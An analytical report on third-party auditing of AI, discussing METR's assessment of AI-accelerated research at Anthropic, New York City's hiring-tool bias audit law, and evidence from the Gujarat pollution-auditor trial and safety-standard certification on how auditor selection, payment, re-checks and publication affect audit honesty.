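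The levels are useful mainly because they distinguish between independent audits that people might otherwise treat as equivalent, but they don't settle the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check developers against their own policies, the law and industry best practice, and to be able to define their own metrics instead of accepting the company's. This protects against developers choosing easy tests, but it also means that two good auditors could reach different results on the same model, and a customer wouldn't know which to believe.

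They would deal with part of this through an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and people who move between developers and audit firms to observe a cooling-off period. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate, audit or insure AI, and would gain if the idea were widely adopted. The proposals on independence are easier to trust because they would restrict those same organisations.

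### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An informative recent case is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It concerns how fast Anthropic's AI is improving. This matters because a developer that uses AI to build better AI could reach dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them.

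| | |
|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal company data |
| What it concluded | Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research |
| What Anthropic redacted | Most of the evidence that METR had found most informative |
| Anthropic's reason | The evidence could help other developers speed up |

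In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In November, METR found that Anthropic's next risk report, from August, had understated this acceleration.

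Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind. A company's own framework can still work as a criterion, since outsiders could compare METR's estimate with Anthropic's published commitment. However, an auditor would find it much harder to judge whether a company ought to have expected a speed-up than to check whether one has happened.

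METR's work was closer to an external evaluation than to an audit, as those terms were defined for the hiring tool. METR estimated a quantity and did not report on each item in a list of requirements, so the assessment would not by itself satisfy the Illinois law. It seems to fall between two levels on the AAL scale, because METR had the non-public information of AAL-2 but addressed only one question.

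The redactions are the weak point. Anthropic plausibly argues that details of how AI speeds up research would be valuable to competitors, and that publishing them could make everyone move faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Illinois would probably allow them, since a developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets or public safety as long as it describes the justification.

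An evaluator can tell readers whether the redactions are reasonable, but this doesn't always happen. In March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its review covered the redactions for the public version. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

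METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings and Anthropic's willingness to give it access both count in favour of this kind of scrutiny. But the arrangement depends on the developer's cooperation, and METR said after a pilot review in 2025 that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. Such scrutiny may therefore not work on the uncooperative companies that most need it.

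### Writing standards now or waiting

Developers and auditors will need criteria by 2028, but a new SC 42 project might not reach the approval stage until 2030. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the roughly eighteen months before the audit duty starts as time to build the expertise that the law requires. If standards bodies wait until methods mature, developers and their auditors will settle the criteria themselves, and later committees may find the resulting practices difficult to change.

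The case for waiting is also strong. Anthropic's survey looked like reasonable evidence until METR examined it, and a standard written a year earlier might have recommended surveys of that kind. Once a test is in a standard, developers have a reason to train for it, and a committee needs years to replace it. Models are also changing faster. If METR's estimate is right, a year between audits of Anthropic now brings about as much progress on well-specified tasks as two years did before. A standard that takes four years to write could be about models that nobody uses any more.

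The two sides are partly talking about different things, because audit procedures change much more slowly than methods for testing models.

| Subject | Write a standard now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' independence and conflicts of interest | Yes | Financial auditing has decades of experience to borrow |
| What auditors may see, and what notes they may keep | Yes | Developers will otherwise negotiate this one contract at a time |
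| What the report contains, including redactions | Yes | Readers need to be able to compare reports |
| When a finding expires | Yes, in general terms | A new model can make last month's finding worthless |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Not yet | Short guidance is easier to replace |
| How much risk is acceptable | No | A public authority should decide this |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding should lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. Findings about a developer's board committee might then remain valid for a year, while findings from a test of its safeguards might remain valid until the next model update.

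For the last two rows, a regulator that can act in months is a better choice than a committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. Congress has passed no such law, so the closest equivalent may be New York's new office, if its rulemaking authority is broad enough. Illinois has a slower process for correcting its rules. Its emergency management agency must report every year on developments in frontier safety and recommend any changes to the Act, but the first report isn't due until 1 January 2029, a year after the audits begin.

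## Evidence on whether audits and certificates work

Illinois will make frontier developers pay for yearly audits starting in 2028, and some buyers of AI already ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. There is little direct evidence that these audits or certificates make AI less harmful.

Audits can help job applicants only if companies that sell hiring tools get them, auditors truthfully report any gap in how the tools score men and women, and the companies then act on the reports. Suppose 100 companies sell hiring tools that mark women down. If 60 of them get an audit, auditors report the fault at half of those, and half of the companies with a bad report fix the tool, only 15 of the 100 tools improve. A law could therefore lead to many audits but help few applicants. Researchers have mostly studied these three steps separately, and in different industries.

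### Whether audits take place

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group (0.73 for women in the March test). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

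For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, as a keen applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

The students found no audit report for about 95% of employers, but the study can't establish how many of these employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have been waiting for an auditor. Follow-up emails also turned up two posted reports that the students had missed. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that is hiding an audit from one that never needed it.

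Employers have a lot of say in whether they need an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same hiring tool and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own procedure. Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted in Law360, says employers can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

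Fear of lawsuits is another plausible explanation. A ratio below 0.8 fails the US agencies' four-fifths rule of thumb, so publishing one could help a rejected applicant's lawyer. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors were speaking from memory and had not counted cases, but their accounts are consistent with the suspiciously good published results.

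Each explanation is probably right for some employers, but the survey had too few replies to show which is more common. One employer did say it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, though this may not have helped applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too.

Weak enforcement made it easier to ignore the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

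All 32 companies had published something, so this comparison doesn't show how many other companies should have published but didn't. Timko and Schmidt describe the agency's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits. The agency saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most callers end up at the wrong office. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

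Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it. This may be changing. The agency has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects its enforcement in general to become more aggressive.

### Whether auditors report truthfully

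Even a published audit may reveal little about a tool. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published under the New York law up to early November 2024. The law lets auditors use "test data" if an employer has too few records of real applicants. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, so the ratios they reported were unrelated to how the tool treats anyone.

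Missing data were a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool shortlists 150 of 500 men and 110 of 500 women, and another 100 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 110 in 600, and the ratio of their rate to the men's would drop from 0.73 to 0.61. If it shortlisted all 100, the women's rate would be 210 in 600 and the ratio 1.17, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the employer had a serious problem or none.

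Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They admit the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants are divided among groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure is 28%.

None of this shows that auditors lied, which can only be checked by repeating their measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, certain heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

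The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a package of changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
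- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end of the study, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of these plants so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for smoke particles that were just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
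| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit when auditors measured instead of engineers, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for smoke particles, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

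Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system. The result therefore wasn't due to better auditors joining the scheme. The same firms reported more honestly when plants could no longer choose, pay or drop them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but other things may have changed that year. The reforms also didn't lead to more audits. In the first year, between a quarter and a third of the plants in each group submitted no report, although the rules set closure as the penalty.

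### Whether audited firms behave better

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had emissions measured at both groups of plants. Average pollution was lower in the reformed group by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

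The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to a severe penalty. By that reasoning, Local Law 144 should do little about bias on its own, because it penalises employers for having no audit but not for a bad result.

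Those auditors measured smoke and waste water. A certificate for a management system is further removed from results, so research on workplace safety is a closer comparison for ISO/IEC 42001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a safety standard that required certain procedures but no particular injury rate and has since been replaced by ISO 45001. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes how they combined certification companies' records with US government injury data.

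According to BSI, injury and illness rates fell by 20% at firms that adopted the standard, in a study that it says included roughly 300 certified workplaces. BSI, which sells these certificates, also says the research was able to "conclusively prove" the value of such a standard. That wording is too strong because the firms had chosen to get certified.

Careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose certified factories have four injuries per 100 workers a year and other factories have five. If the certified factories already had four before they applied, the certificate did not reduce injuries, though it would still help a buyer find a safe supplier. If their rate fell from five to four while the others stayed at five, the certificate looks much more useful. According to BSI, Viswanathan and colleagues compared certified workplaces with uncertified ones of similar size in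 similar industries. This removes some obvious differences, but a firm might appoint a keen new safety manager who applies for the certificate and also prevents accidents. Only random assignment, as in Gujarat, fully deals with this problem.

Other results for the same standard are less encouraging. Of six Iranian companies, three were certified, and safety improved after certification at only one of them. The analysis of all six found no fall in injuries during certified years. Six companies are too few to overturn the American result, but they show that a firm can hold the certificate without becoming safer.

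### Users of ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF

No published study seems to measure whether ISO/IEC 42001 holders cause less harm than similar firms without the certificate. *CORTEX* (2025) cites two studies, from logistics and healthcare, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after firms implemented the standard, but none of these gains is a measure of harm.

*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the British arm of the logistics company TVS SCS matched ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing management systems. Such accounts are useful to other firms planning the same work, but one firm's description of its procedures can't show what would have happened without them.

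*CEDAR-42001* (2026) tests a more demanding way of assessing firms against the standard. The method distinguishes between meeting a requirement and having strong evidence that the underlying practice is mature. At a fictional organisation, about 90% of the items met the standard, but only 34% of those earned a high assurance rating. That share ranged from 22% to 46% under other scoring rules. Because the organisation is fictional, the figures don't show how common weak practices are among real certificate holders. The paper calls for studies of working management systems that compare assessors' results with independent technical tests.

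Studying users of NIST's AI RMF would be harder still, because without certificates there is no list of them.

### From factories to AI

Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, among the many schemes in which the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. ISO/IEC 42001 certification and the Illinois audits work the same way, so an AI auditor who wants to be hired again has much the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor in Gujarat.

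AI audits may also be less prone to corruption, because large audit firms may worry more about their reputations than small ones in a crowded market do. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but they cite recent American history as evidence that reputation isn't enough without oversight. Nobody has measured how often AI auditors misreport, so it would be wrong to assume a rate like Gujarat's.

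The measurement methods used in Gujarat carry over less well to AI audits. The engineers there could repeat a reading at the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. Local Law 144 leaves much more open, including how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Even where the city's rules give a formula, auditors apply it differently. An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed one, yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above one in 54% of the audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list metrics and data reliability among the difficulties they met in building software for these audits. If two honest auditors can get different answers, a disagreement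 between an audit and a re-check doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

The system may also have changed since the audit. A boiler changes little in two weeks, but the hiring company's supplier can replace the language model overnight. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. They found no follow-up to 12 of the 25 reports from 2023.

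Smoke can't be measured again once it has left the chimney, but a company can often keep an old version of its software tool and the applications used to test it. A second auditor could then repeat the March test exactly, at little cost. This works only if the company is required to keep both and any outside supplier still offers the old model.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

The evidence from Gujarat favours taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the audited company. A regulator could charge every maker of hiring tools a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign auditors from an approved list. The fee has to cover real testing, since an underpaid auditor will be tempted to copy last year's figures. Paying auditors more for accuracy might also be worthwhile, but it requires re-checks that people trust.

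Random assignment is harder for frontier developers because few auditors understand their models and learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. An Illinois regulator could, for example, randomly pick one of four qualified auditors for a three-year term and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as the auditor's work for a competitor. With a much longer term, there is a risk that auditors may grow too close to a client.

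The prospect of selling other services to a client can also make an auditor more lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reviews research on financial auditors and reports that they tend to do worse audits when their clients seem willing to buy such services. It also criticises a "cooperative audit" of the hiring-software firm Pymetrics, in which the company helped decide what questions the auditors would ask. A ban on selling advice to audit clients would address the first problem, and the regulator could address the second by setting the questions itself.

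These rules should extend to subcontractors. An auditor of a hiring tool may need a specialist to examine the language model inside it. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, may contract out such work, and that lead auditors in finance already struggle to supervise others. If the developer could recommend the specialist, it would regain some of the influence that the assignment rule removed.

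### Re-checks

Inspectors can re-check a sample of audits instead of all of them. If an auditor falsifies ten test results and inspectors repeat a random 20% of the auditor's tests, there is about an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The inspectors should not compete with the auditor for work, and the auditor shouldn't know in advance which tests they will repeat.

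Accreditation bodies currently check ISO/IEC 42001 auditors by watching them work, which is weaker in this respect because almost anyone works carefully while being watched. They could also send a second team, without telling the auditors, to a few clients whose audits have already finished. For a hiring tool, the team would rerun the bias test on the stored version. It should allow for chance by investigating only large differences or a pattern that always favours the client.

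Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the whole Gujarat package, including re-checks, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Re-checking a frontier model would cost far more, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the benefit.

### Publication

The Gujarat trial offers little guidance on publishing audit results, because its auditors reported to a regulator and not to the public. In New York, publication let outsiders discover the random test data and the missing applicants, but it may also have led employers with bad results to hide them.

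A sensible compromise would be to require every employer to file the full audit with the regulator, which would publish a standard summary in a public register. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of this kind that keeps old audits available. The summary should give the tool's version, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. To hide a bad audit, an employer would then have to withhold it from the regulator, which is more serious than leaving it off a website.

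The register would still be incomplete if employers could decide that the law doesn't cover them. Wright and colleagues propose defining the law's scope by what a tool does, so it would cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight a recruiter claims to give it. A city reluctant to go that far could at least require employers to register the tool and state why they think it is exempt. Researchers would then know how many employers use such tools, and the regulator could check a sample of the stated reasons.

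New York could also test these ideas before requiring them of all employers. It could assign auditors to a random half of the registered employers, let the rest choose their own, and repeat some of the tests in both groups. If the assigned auditors reported larger gaps between men and women for similar tools, and the repeat tests confirmed their results, the city would have good evidence that letting employers choose their auditors was distorting the results. A year later, it could compare how the two groups' tools treated women.
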